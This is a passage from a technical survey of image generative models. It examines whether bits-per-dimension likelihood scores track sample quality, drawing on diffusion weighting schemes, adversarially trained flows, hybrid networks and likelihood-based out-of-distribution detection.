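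The split between 1.78 and 1.97 bits depends on some choices in the model. The least noisy version, x₁, has noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3 colour levels, and a smaller value would move bits from the last term into the earlier ones. Ho and colleagues recover each colour value from x₁ independently, and they note that a stronger decoder, such as an autoregressive one, could replace this step. Such a decoder might predict some of the 1.97 bits. The message is a way of interpreting the bound, not a working compressor, since no practical method can send such random samples for whole images in the stated number of bits.

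The first rows of the table limit where later improvements can have come from. The diffusion model of Kingma and colleagues reached 2.65 on CIFAR-10 in 2021, 1.10 lower than the 3.75 here. Transmitting the first 900 steps using no bits at all would lower the score by only 0.12. At least 0.98 of the improvement must therefore have come from finer detail, some of it visible and some not.

Esfandiari and colleagues provide more direct evidence by combining two networks. One, trained for sample quality, starts from pure noise, and the other, trained for likelihood, takes over for the last, least noisy part of the process. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for different switching points, with their settings converted to colour levels.

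| Noise level at which the likelihood network takes over | bpd | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.21 | 2.02 |
| 0.5 colour levels | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| 1.5 colour levels | 2.69 | 2.03 |
| 4.5 colour levels | 2.63 | 2.01 |
| From the start | 2.64 | 9.37 |

Using the likelihood network only where the noise is below half a colour level, and the other network elsewhere, improved the score by 0.38 bits per dimension and left FID almost unchanged. Switching at 4.5 levels matched the likelihood network's score and kept the other network's sample quality. The same switch on the older version of ImageNet-32 lowered the score from 4.04 to 3.74 and FID from 7.38 to 7.26.

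### Coarse structure first in autoregressive models

An ordinary autoregressive model generates all eight bits of one pixel before it starts the next, so it fixes the noise in one corner before it has determined what the picture shows. Ho and colleagues point out that a diffusion process that hid one colour value at a time would be an autoregressive model. They interpret Gaussian diffusion as using a generalised ordering, from coarse to fine across the whole image, that could not be produced by reordering the pixels. Several earlier papers had given autoregressive models a coarse-to-fine order by other means.

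Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *PixelCNN Models with Auxiliary Variables for Natural Image Modeling*, observed that samples from autoregressive models had good textures but few recognisable objects. They suspected that unpredictable texture dominated the training objective and that learning shapes therefore did little to improve it. To test this, they had the model also generate an auxiliary variable, a greyscale copy of the image with only 16 shades. One network learned the greyscale copies, and another, with separate parameters, learned to add colour and texture.

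A model that used one network for the greyscale image and another for the colour and texture scored 2.98 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. The greyscale image, which shows the objects and their shapes, accounted for only 0.459 of this, or 15%, and the colour and texture for 2.52. PixelCNN++, whose architecture both networks used, had a better score of 2.92, but the model's developers found their own samples much more coherent, with recognisable cars, dogs and horses.

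Kolesnikov and Lampert also gave the second network, which accounted for 85% of the score, greyscale copies of real test photographs, and its coloured versions looked as plausible as the originals. They concluded that better samples would mainly require a better greyscale model. However, they judged the samples by eye, and the extra capacity from using an additional network could explain part of the improvement.

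Menick and Kalchbrenner found that samples could become more coherent without a change in score. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, their model scored 3.08 bits per dimension whether it generated all eight bits together or the three leading bits first. Samples generated with the leading bits first had an overall coherence that the ordinary model's samples usually lacked. They then added an even coarser stage. The model generated a 32 by 32 picture with three bits per colour value, enlarged it, and filled in the other five bits last. This seemed to produce successful samples more often, again without affecting the score. Splitting the bits doubles the number of parameters, so the extra capacity may have played a role here too, though it did not change the score.

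In *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders*, De Fauw, Dieleman and Simonyan (2019) argue that likelihood training rewards a model far more for capturing local correlations than for capturing long-range structure, though the latter arguably matters more to human vision. They trained an encoder to summarise each 128 by 128 image as a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each with 256 possible values. A large network learned to generate the codes, and a smaller one turned them into pixels.

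In one version, the encoder learned by "masked self-prediction", in which a network predicts a pixel from an image with a square around that pixel hidden. With a 7 by 7 square, the nearest visible pixels are four positions away, so the network can't use immediate neighbours and the codes capture longer-range structure. In the other, the encoder learned from a network trained to reconstruct the image with the smallest squared error.

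The codes are too small to affect the score much. The grid holds 1,024 codes of 8 bits each, or 8,192 bits, and the image has 49,152 colour values. The codes therefore account for at most 0.17 bits per dimension, while the two versions have total scores of 3.34 and 3.41. If we replaced the large network with one that chose codes uniformly at random, the score would worsen by less than 0.17, though the pictures would presumably lose their overall structure. De Fauw and colleagues therefore call the total "not particularly informative".

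Human raters who compared the two versions chose the masked one 51% of the time, although its score was worse by 0.07 bits per dimension. Separating structure from detail still didn't make the samples look as realistic as BigGAN's or real images. On a realism scale from 1 to 5, the better of the two versions averaged 1.43, about the same as Menick and Kalchbrenner's model at 1.45. BigGAN, a large GAN, reached 2.11, and real images at that resolution reached 2.94.

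### Why latent models discard detail

Most large image generators now take this logic further by removing fine detail from images before the generative model processes them. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) base their case for this approach partly on the rate–distortion results of Ho and colleagues. Rombach and colleagues distinguish perceptual compression, which removes high-frequency detail, from semantic compression, in which the model learns what images contain and how they are composed. A diffusion model can give imperceptible detail less weight in training, but its network still processes every pixel at every step. They put the training time of the most powerful pixel-based models at 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor.

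Latent diffusion starts by training an autoencoder to compress each image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent code. A diffusion model then learns to generate these codes. For example, if the encoder shrinks each side of a 256 by 256 image by a factor of 8 and stores four numbers per position, it reduces 196,608 colour values to 4,096 numbers.

A pixel likelihood would also have to account for the small differences between the decoded picture and the original photograph, but the decoder outputs one picture per code and assigns no probabilities to those differences. The method was designed to leave them out because modeling them takes a lot of computation. A latent model can therefore generate excellent pictures without having a bits-per-dimension score.

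Even the amount of information in the code is hard to determine. *Unified Latents (UL)* (2026) explains that the decoder in the original method lacks a likelihood-based loss, so researchers have to set the penalty on the code by hand. UL instead adds a fixed amount of Gaussian noise to the code and trains the encoder together with a diffusion model whose minimum noise level matches that noise. This gives a tight upper bound on the number of bits in the code, and the method reached an FID of 1.4 on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels. However, the bound still leaves out the bits needed to recover the exact pixels.

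Recent work on raw pixels also suggests that the computation they require is the main reason to avoid them. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained autoregressive transformers on 32 by 32 photographs to find the best way to split a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. The lowest prediction loss required more than 400 training pixels per parameter, whereas language models need about 20 tokens, or pieces of text, per parameter. The researchers also had the models generate the bottom half of each picture from the top half, and measured the quality of the results. The best completions required even more data per parameter than the lowest loss did. A developer who chooses the model size by prediction loss will thus not get the best pictures for a given amount of computation. Yan and colleagues nevertheless expect pixel-by-pixel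 modelling to become feasible within five years if computing budgets keep growing at their recent rate.

### Texture is part of realism

Bits beyond the first few also matter. In the diffusion example, the picture after 900 steps still has an error of 12 levels, and the next 1.66 bits per dimension add much of what separates a sharp photograph from a blurred one. Only the 1.97 bits per dimension after that can safely be considered invisible.

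Fine detail is also distinct from low-order bits. Black print on white paper is fine detail, but it changes the high-order bits of the pixels. Conversely, the low-order bits help make a clear sky look smooth. With three bits per colour value, neighbouring shades are 32 levels apart and the sky breaks up into bands. With five bits, they are 8 levels apart, and the steps can still be visible in smooth areas.

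A latent model's decoder still has to produce convincing texture, but the texture needn't match the original photograph pixel by pixel. Rombach and colleagues trained their autoencoder with a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them, and with a discriminator that classifies small patches as real or reconstructed. They used both because training on pixel differences alone makes reconstructions blurry.

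Bits per dimension is stricter than a viewer's judgement because it depends on the exact arrangement of details. Suppose a patch of gravel has 2^200 equally likely arrangements, all of which look alike to a viewer. A perfect model needs 200 bits to encode the one in a given photograph. A model that always draws the same arrangement would be just as convincing in any single picture, but it would give zero probability to photographs with any other arrangement. If a model draws smooth grey in place of the gravel, however, the viewer will notice and the score will also get worse.

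## Do better scores bring better samples in experiments?

Making a network larger or training it longer usually improves both bits per dimension and sample quality. Changing the training objective, however, often improves one and worsens the other, even with the same network and dataset. The most informative experiments therefore hold the architecture fixed, since comparing, say, a GAN with an autoregressive model changes both the architecture and the objective.

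### The same flow with different objectives

GANs normally have no bpd, so early comparisons with likelihood-trained models relied on estimates. In 2017, two groups avoided the need for estimates by using a normalizing flow as the generator of a GAN, since a flow's density can be computed whatever objective it was trained on.

In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) trained Real NVP, a flow made of coupling layers, on CIFAR-10 in three ways. They trained one version to maximise likelihood and another as a Wasserstein GAN, in which a critic network learns to give real images higher values than generated ones and the generator learns to close the gap. They trained a third, hybrid version to minimise the sum of the adversarial loss and the negative log-likelihood.

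They measured sample quality with the Inception Score, which depends on how a trained classifier labels the generated images:

IS = exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))]).

Here p(y|x) is the classifier's distribution over classes for a generated image x, and p(y) is the average of these distributions over all generated images. Higher scores are better, and a model scores high if the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes.

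| Training objective | bpd | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Adversarial | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Both | 4.21 | 3.90 |

The adversarially trained flow has nearly twice the Inception Score of the likelihood-trained one, but its bpd is worse than the 8 bits that uniform guessing would give. During adversarial training, the likelihood mostly got worse as the samples improved. It worsened equally on training and validation images, so the flow was not simply memorising its training data.

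The hybrid objective gave a compromise on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST, with a simpler flow called NICE, it did best on both likelihood and sample score. After the correction for pixel scaling, its MNIST likelihood converts to about 1.85 bpd, compared with 1.86 for pure likelihood training and 5.05 for pure adversarial training. Its samples scored slightly higher than the adversarial version's on a variant of the Inception Score.

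Another test by Grover and colleagues casts doubt on the sample-quality metric. They placed a Gaussian of equal width on every training image, which gives the noisy lookup table described earlier. For some widths, this trivial model beat the adversarially trained flow on both likelihood and the sample-quality metric, on both datasets. The Inception Score doesn't compare samples with the training images, so it can't detect copying.

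*Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (Danihelka et al., 2017) reports a similar experiment on photographs of celebrities' faces, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, with samples judged by eye. The shallowest flow, with seven transformations, learned only locally coherent patches under likelihood training, but produced more coherent faces under adversarial training. The deepest flow, with 19 transformations, reached 4.27 bpd on validation images after likelihood training. After adversarial training, its bpd was worse than that of a uniform distribution. All 19,867 validation images had low likelihoods, so the poor average was not due to a few outliers.

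Danihelka and colleagues also scored each model's own samples, which helps to explain the result. Samples from the likelihood-trained flow scored 4.35 bpd, close to that model's score on real faces. Samples from the adversarially trained flow scored −1.12 bpd. The score can be negative because it is computed from a probability density, which can exceed 1. On average, this flow's distribution was only about 2^(−1.12), or 0.46, colour levels wide in each dimension. Its output was concentrated on a thin surface in the space of images, and a real face even slightly off that surface had almost no density.

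A very bad score of this kind is a poor guide to visible quality. It may also overstate the problem, since both groups added uniform dequantization noise when evaluating. That noise is wider than the surface, so it can push even a well-placed image off the surface, and better-adapted noise might give a tighter bound. Whatever the exact figure, the same architecture can produce better-looking samples with a far worse score, so the difference comes from the objective rather than from GAN generators being better networks.

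### How diffusion training weights noise levels

In diffusion models, researchers can shift the balance between score and samples without adding a critic. They only have to change how much each noise level counts in training. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, write the common objectives in a single form:

L_w(x) = ½ ∫ w(λ) E‖ε̂(z_λ, λ) − ε‖² dλ.

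λ, the natural logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, describes the noise level. It is large for a nearly clean image and very negative for almost pure noise. The network receives the noisy image z_λ and predicts the noise ε that was added to it. The weight w(λ) determines how much an error at that noise level counts in the loss. If w is 1 everywhere, the loss is the variational bound up to a constant, so minimising it improves the bound on bits per dimension.

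The popular noise-prediction loss implicitly gives some noise levels more weight than others. Training draws a random time, adds the corresponding noise and minimises the plain squared error of the prediction, but the noise schedule makes some levels come up more often. With the widely used cosine schedule, the resulting weight is proportional to sech(λ/2) = 2/(e^(λ/2) + e^(−λ/2)), where λ is the log signal-to-noise ratio. This bell-shaped curve peaks where signal and noise are equally strong. For pixel values scaled to between −1 and 1, noise of one colour level corresponds to λ of about 9.7, where the weight is only 1.6% of its maximum, whereas the variational bound gives that level full weight.

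Any positive weighting has the same optimum for a perfect network, because the network receives λ as an input and could learn the best possible prediction separately for every noise level. Real networks have limited capacity and training time, so the weighting determines where they make their errors. Near-invisible noise accounts for most of the bits, but what the picture shows depends on the high noise levels.

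Kingma and Gao also prove that many of these weighted losses are still likelihood objectives, although for different images. Their condition is that the weight never decreases as the noise increases. Let B(t) be the part of the bound that comes from noise levels at or above time t. Up to a constant, this is the variational bound for an image that already contains the noise of time t. Integration by parts turns the weighted loss into

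L_w = w(0) B(0) + ∫₀¹ w′(t) B(t) dt + constant,

where w(t) is the weight at time t and w′(t) is its rate of increase. Since w′(t) is never negative, this is an average of bounds for images with different amounts of added noise.

The arithmetic is easier to see with only three noise ranges. Suppose that the losses at low, medium and high noise are a, b and c, and that their weights are ¼, ½ and 1. Then

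¼a + ½b + c = ¼(a + b + c) + ¼(b + c) + ½c.

Training puts a quarter of the emphasis on the likelihood of clean images, a quarter on that of slightly noisy images and half on that of very noisy ones. Fine detail is already lost in the noisy images, so predicting it does little to improve their likelihood.

Flow matching with straight paths satisfies the condition, as does the common v-prediction objective with the cosine schedule. The noise-prediction loss does not, because its bell-shaped weighting also gives little weight to the noisiest images, so some of the bounds enter with a negative sign. Kingma and Gao matched the best published sample quality on ImageNet at the time using new weightings that satisfy the condition. A likelihood objective can therefore produce excellent pictures if it mostly concerns noisy images, but bits per dimension measures only the bound for clean images.

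### What reweighting does to the two measures

*Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Nichol and Dhariwal, 2021) tests three objectives on the same architecture: noise prediction, the variational bound, and a hybrid that adds the bound, weighted by 0.001, to the noise-prediction loss. The table shows the results with a cosine schedule of 4,000 steps.

| Dataset and training steps | Objective | bpd | FID |
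|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500,000 | Noise prediction | 3.26 | 3.05 |
| | Hybrid | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| | Variational bound | 2.94 | 11.47 |
| ImageNet-64, 200,000 | Noise prediction | 3.68 | 27.0 |
| | Hybrid | 3.62 | 28.0 |
| | Variational bound | 3.57 | 56.7 |
| ImageNet-64, 1.5 million | Hybrid | 3.57 | 19.2 |
| | Variational bound | 3.53 | 40.1 |

Within each group, a better score goes with a worse FID. Two of the ImageNet-64 models have the same score of 3.57, but one has an FID of 19.2 and the other 56.7. (The ImageNet figures use 10,000 generated images, which raises FID somewhat for all of these models.)

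The hybrid improves the score while barely worsening FID because it uses separate objectives to train two parts of the network's prediction. At each denoising step, the network predicts the average of the next, slightly cleaner image and the variance around it. Nichol and Dhariwal blocked the gradient so that the bound trained only the variances, while noise prediction trained the averages. With thousands of steps, the choice of variance hardly affects the pictures, but it does affect the number of bits in the last steps, when the image is nearly clean.

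The bound is hard to optimise, which may explain part of the difference. At first, training on it directly gave worse likelihoods than the hybrid, even on the training images, because its gradients were much noisier. To fix this, Nichol and Dhariwal sampled the noise levels with the largest losses more often and corrected for the uneven sampling. This reduced the gradient noise and produced the best likelihoods in the table, but FID remained poor.

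Kim, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Truncation*, examined which noise levels cause the conflict. Diffusion models are trained only down to a minimum noise level. On CIFAR-10, lowering this minimum from 0.001 to 0.00001 (in the units of their noise schedule) improved the score from 3.04 to 2.97 bpd but worsened FID from 7.04 to 8.29. They suspected that training at tiny noise levels left the network less accurate at large ones.

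To test this, three networks trained with different smallest noise levels each began generating pictures from pure noise. At a fixed intermediate noise level, the same fourth network took over and finished all the pictures. The FIDs were 6.84, 8.04 and 8.29, slightly further apart than the 7.04, 8.17 and 8.29 the three networks had reached alone. The difference in FID therefore came from the networks' errors at high noise.

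Soft Truncation, their remedy, randomly varies the smallest noise level during training. For each batch of images, it draws a cutoff time τ and trains only on later, noisier times. The cutoff's probability density is proportional to 1/τ^k, so small cutoffs are more likely than large ones. A time t counts only in batches whose cutoff is below t, so its average weight is the usual likelihood weight multiplied by the probability that τ ≤ t. If k = 1 and times run from 0.00001 to 1, this probability is 0.2 at a time of 0.0001 and 0.8 at a time of 0.1. On average, Soft Truncation is thus another weighting of the kind that Kingma and Gao later analysed.

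Kim and colleagues compared it with the likelihood weighting and with a "variance weighting", which corresponds to the noise-prediction loss. All the models in the table have the same architecture.

| Training | CIFAR-10 bpd | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet-32 bpd | ImageNet-32 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood weighting | 3.03 | 6.70 | 3.92 | 12.68 |
| Variance weighting | 3.21 | 3.90 | 3.95 | 9.22 |
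| Soft Truncation, k = 0.9 | 3.03 | 3.45 | 3.90 | 8.42 |

Soft Truncation equals or beats the likelihood weighting on bpd and beats the variance weighting on FID. With ordinary likelihood training of this architecture, lowering the smallest time from 0.001 to 0.00001 improved bpd from 3.51 to 3.03 but worsened FID from 6.21 to 6.70. With Soft Truncation (k = 1), the same change improved both, bpd from 3.51 to 3.01 and FID from 5.14 to 3.96.

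A control experiment suggests that the choice of weights does not fully explain Soft Truncation's results. Kim and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way with the weights that Soft Truncation has on average for k = 1. It reached 3.06 bpd and an FID of 6.11, both worse than Soft Truncation's 3.01 and 3.96. The two methods minimise the same expected loss, so the difference must come from how training proceeds. In ordinary likelihood training, about a quarter of the random times fall below 0.005, on a scale that runs to 1. Soft Truncation regularly gives the network batches with none of these times, which may help it learn the noisier levels better.

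### Combining two trained networks

Esfandiari and colleagues used a quality-trained network at high noise and a likelihood-trained one at low noise, so the two goals did not compete within a single network. The networks had different noise schedules, so at each step the method finds the time in the active network's training schedule that has the same signal-to-noise ratio as the current sample. Neither network needs further training.

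The table gives results for several switching points, with noise levels converted to colour levels. ImageNet-32 is the older version.

| Likelihood network takes over at | CIFAR-10 bpd | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet-32 bpd | ImageNet-32 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| 4.5 colour levels | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.74 | 7.26 |
| 14 colour levels | 2.62 | 2.14 | 3.72 | 6.98 |
| 41 colour levels | 2.62 | 2.82 | 3.72 | 6.58 |
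| 124 colour levels | 2.63 | 4.75 | 3.72 | 6.72 |
| From the start | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |

On CIFAR-10, the combination that switches at 4.5 levels slightly beats the likelihood network on bpd and the quality network on FID. On ImageNet-32, switching at 41 levels matches the likelihood network's 3.72 bpd and gives an FID of 6.58, clearly better than the FID of either network alone.

A single model can therefore have both good likelihood and good samples. The two figures in each row describe the same model, because Esfandiari and colleagues used the same combined ODE to compute the likelihood and to generate the pictures. Because of how the original networks were trained, one had learned the low noise levels poorly and the other the high ones, so each was worse on one measure.

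The variational bound is a sum of contributions from each noise level, so it can be used to find which levels account for the difference between the networks. On CIFAR-10 the bound is 3.21 bpd for the quality network and 2.65 bpd for both the likelihood network and the combination that switches at 4.5 levels. The combination and the likelihood network differ only above 4.5 levels, where their contributions to the bound agree to within about 0.01 bpd. The quality network's disadvantage of 0.56 bpd must therefore come from noise below 4.5 levels.

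Yet the difference between FIDs of 2.01 and 9.37 comes from the range above 4.5 levels. Between the switches at 14 and 124 levels, FID more than doubles on CIFAR-10 while bpd changes by 0.01. A large improvement in sample quality can therefore barely change a score reported to two decimal places, as we would expect, since only a tiny share of the code describes an image's coarse structure.

Some of the likelihood network's poor FID comes from the limited range of noise levels it was trained on. Training stopped at a level where the image still had about 8% of its original amplitude, but generation started from pure noise, which didn't quite match the network's training inputs. The quality network had been trained on noisier images. Using it only for noise levels beyond the likelihood network's range lowered FID from 9.37 to 7.73 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.85 to 7.11 on ImageNet-32, and left bpd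 unchanged.

It is unclear how far the method extends. The combination stores two networks, so it has more parameters than either one. Esfandiari and colleagues chose the switching point by looking at the results, and the best point differed between the datasets. They tested only images of 32 by 32 pixels. For a given network and training budget, a trade-off may well remain, since capacity and training used for one noise level aren't available for another. But Soft Truncation reduced the trade-off within a single network of the same size, so the extra parameters probably don't explain the whole effect.

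### Dividing compute between model size and data

Even with the same training objective, the model size and amount of data that give the best predictions can differ from those that give the best images. Yan and colleagues studied this in the autoregressive transformers mentioned earlier, using a set of 300 million photographs. For each of several compute budgets, they trained seven networks of different depths and widths, giving the smaller ones more data so that every run within a budget used the same amount of computation. They then fitted a curve to find the best model size for each budget, and a power law across budgets.

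For the lowest prediction loss on 32 by 32 images, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.55, where C is the training compute, and the best amount of data grew as C^0.45. For the best image completions, the exponents were 0.49 and 0.51. With 10,000 times as much compute, a developer seeking the lowest loss would train a model 158 times as large on 63 times as much data, while one seeking the best completions would train a model 91 times as large on 110 times as much data.

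Yan and colleagues measured completion by giving each model the top half of 2,048 ImageNet validation images and having it generate four versions of each bottom half, pixel by pixel. They compared the completed images with the originals using the same Fréchet distance formula as FID, but with features from DINOv2 instead of Inception-v3. DINOv2's features reportedly match human preferences better. For a run with five times their largest compute budget, the scaling fit predicted a distance of 244, and the measured value was 240.

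This measure is limited evidence about sample quality, because half of every completed image is real and the model never has to generate a subject from scratch. The mixture of a good model with noise would do well on this test, although nearly all its unprompted samples are noise. The distances also can't be compared with ordinary FIDs. The loss isn't quite bits per dimension, because the model predicts each pixel as one colour from a fixed set rather than as three colour values.

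The gap between the exponents is also small, and each exponent was estimated from only a handful of compute budgets. The two plans differ only moderately at the scales tested, and the figures for 10,000 times the compute extrapolate far beyond those scales. Loss and completions both improved with more compute, though the best way to divide that compute was different for each. The experiment does not show that lower loss makes completions worse.

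### When score and quality improve together

The clearest evidence that likelihood can track human judgement comes from very small images. In *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics of Natural Images?*, Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge (2013) asked people to tell patches of real photographs from patches that matched a model's statistics. Likelihood accurately predicted how well people did, and models with better likelihoods produced patches that were harder to tell from real ones. At 5 by 5 pixels or larger, though, no model's patches were completely indistinguishable from real ones.

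This doesn't necessarily carry over to whole images. A greyscale patch of 5 by 5 pixels has only 25 values and contains no objects, so viewers can judge little besides its local texture. A model of whole photographs can predict texture well and still produce no recognisable object. The study also included only models trained using likelihood, the limitation that Theis and colleagues noted.

When Nichol and Dhariwal trained four sizes of one diffusion model design on the larger images of ImageNet-64, using their hybrid objective, both bpd and FID improved with compute. FID followed an approximate power law, but bpd fitted one less well, perhaps because it was approaching a floor or because the models had begun to overfit.

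The flows of Danihelka and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Among the versions trained for likelihood, the shallowest had the worst bpd. The deepest produced samples closest to real faces, as measured by a separately trained critic that estimated the Wasserstein distance between generated and real images. Among the adversarially trained versions, the shallowest and deepest were about equally close, so depth improved the samples mainly in the models trained for likelihood.

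Other changes can also improve both scores and samples. The table shows by how much. Its last row uses results that Esfandiari and colleagues collected for the diffusion ODE method of Zheng, Lu and colleagues.

| Change | bpd | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 diffusion steps instead of 1,000, CIFAR-10 | 3.73 → 3.37 | 3.29 → 2.90 |
| Cosine instead of linear noise schedule, ImageNet-64 | 3.77 → 3.68 | 31.3 → 27.0 |
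| 1.5 million training steps instead of 200,000, ImageNet-64 | 3.62 → 3.57 | 28.0 → 19.2 |
| Data augmentation, CIFAR-10 | 2.57 → 2.42 | 10.74 → 3.76 |

Even when both measures improve, the size of the gain in bits per dimension (bpd) doesn't predict how much better the samples will be. Quadrupling the number of diffusion steps on CIFAR-10 improved bpd by 0.36 and FID by about an eighth. Longer training on ImageNet-64 improved bpd by only 0.05 but FID by almost a third.

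The relationship can disappear when models differ in design. Among published CIFAR-10 results in the same collection, four models score 2.98 or 2.99 bpd. Three are diffusion models or closely related models, with FIDs of 2.92, 6.35 and 10.27. The fourth, a normalizing flow called DenseFlow, has an FID of 34.90. These papers used different dequantization and augmentation, so the models' true scores differ more than the reported ones, but this could hardly explain a twelvefold range in FID.

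The experiments suggest that bits per dimension and sample quality improve together when a change makes the model more accurate at every level of detail, as extra capacity and longer training tend to do. They don't improve together when a change makes the model more accurate at one level and less accurate at another, as a new weighting or an adversarial loss does. A better score is therefore reasonable evidence of better samples between two sizes of the same model trained with the same objective. It is weak evidence between models with different objectives or architectures, unless the researchers also show which noise levels or parts of the image the gain came from.

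## Does a more likely image look better?

Bits per dimension is an average over test images, but the calculation also works for one image. Some researchers have used this number to screen out unusual inputs, and others have pushed generated images towards higher density to make them look more natural. But a higher likelihood, which means fewer bits, does not necessarily make an image more realistic. When researchers looked for the images with the highest likelihood, they mostly found blank, blurry or cartoon-like ones.

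### Searching for the most likely images

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that seeks out the high-density images of a diffusion model. It starts from pure noise and removes noise in the ordinary way until it reaches a chosen level. From there it follows

dz/dt = f(t) z − g(t)² s(z, t),

which is the probability-flow ODE without the factor of ½ in front of the second term. The usual random sampler has the same strong pull towards high density, but it also adds fresh noise at every step, which counteracts the pull. The new sampler leaves out the fresh noise. If the data were Gaussian, it would end almost exactly at the most probable clean image, given the noisy image at which it took over.

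The method is only an approximation for photographs, because their distribution isn't Gaussian. Karczewski and colleagues checked it on CIFAR-10 by comparing its output with 512 ordinary completions at each of several noise levels, and none of the ordinary completions was more likely than the method's output.

The high-density images tended to be blank if the sampler took over at high noise, cartoon-like drawings if it took over at moderate noise, and blurry pictures if it took over at low noise. The training sets, which included photographs of faces and churches, contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model that generates images from text, also produced cartoon-like or blurry images with this sampler, even though every prompt began with "A photo of".

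The table gives the average bits per dimension that each model assigned to its own samples. The ranges cover different samplers or takeover points.

| Training images | Ordinary samples | High-density samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, likelihood-trained model | 4.17 to 4.44 | 0.24 to 2.65 |
| ImageNet-64 | 3.16 | −2.74 to −2.10 |
| Faces (FFHQ), 256 by 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 to −2.58 |
| Churches, 256 by 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 to −0.66 |

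The values can be negative because these are ODE likelihoods, which are densities of continuous values. Karras and colleagues had argued that guidance works because it avoids low-density outliers. Karczewski and colleagues conclude that a good sampler must also avoid the regions of highest density. In practice, ordinary samplers already never return images from those regions.

Two further experiments used real photographs. Karczewski and colleagues blurred 192 test images of faces from FFHQ-256 at six strengths, giving 1,344 images including the originals. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. They then saved all 1,344 images as PNG files, a format that compresses without loss. Smaller files had higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%. However, six sevenths of the images were blurred, and blurring affects both file size and likelihood, so the correlation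 could be weaker among unblurred photographs.

### House numbers and flat colours

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) had already cast doubt on the likelihood of single images. They tested whether unfamiliar inputs could be detected by their low likelihood under a generative model. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and then evaluated it on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Glow scored 2.389 bits per dimension on SVHN and 3.464 on CIFAR-10's test images, so it assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, even though its training data contained none.

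Histograms showed that nearly the whole set of SVHN house numbers had shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers could not explain the average. An autoregressive model and a VAE showed the same effect. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows did not remove it, and SVHN had a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 throughout training. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Constant images, in which every pixel is the same, had the highest likelihood of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

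Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the spread of pixel values. Let p be the model's density, and let Σ_SVHN and Σ_CIFAR be the covariance matrices of the two datasets. If the datasets have the same mean, then approximately

E_SVHN[log p] − E_CIFAR[log p] ≈ ½ Tr(H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean. For the restricted type of flow that they analysed, the density falls away from the mean, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood. The two sets have similar means, but SVHN's variance is 11 to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. In their phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. As this account predicts, moving the pixel values of either dataset towards mid-grey raised its likelihood.

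In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues offer a broader explanation based on image complexity. They scored a dozen datasets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Constant images had the highest likelihoods, followed by drawings and digits on empty backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest. They then simplified the noise by averaging it over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, and the likelihood rose as the blocks grew. Averaging also moves the values towards mid-grey, so this experiment alone can't separate the effect of complexity from that of low contrast.

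They also measured complexity directly, as the size of each image after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood across all the datasets was below −0.9 with every compressor they used. Ranking the images from smallest to largest file would therefore give almost the same order as ranking them from most to least likely under the model, even though a general-purpose image compressor isn't fitted to CIFAR-10.

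If complexity accounts for most of the likelihood, subtracting complexity should show how familiar an image is. Serrà and colleagues subtracted each image's compressed size from the model's code length for it, both in bits per dimension. They measured detection by the AUROC, here the probability that this difference is higher for a randomly chosen outside image than for a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training image. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect detection.

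| Outside images | Glow's code length alone | After subtracting compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 |

The correction works best on images much simpler than CIFAR-10. It helps less with CIFAR-100, which has a similar style but different objects. With PixelCNN++ instead of Glow, the correction improved the CIFAR-100 result only from 0.526 to 0.535. Diffusion models have the same bias. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that image complexity strongly affects the part of the variational bound that comes from low noise levels, which also accounts for most of the bits.

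### Why samples avoid the densest point

A model can give its highest density to images that it never generates, because the probability of generating an image from some region is the density multiplied by the region's volume. In thousands of dimensions, regions can differ far more in volume than in density.

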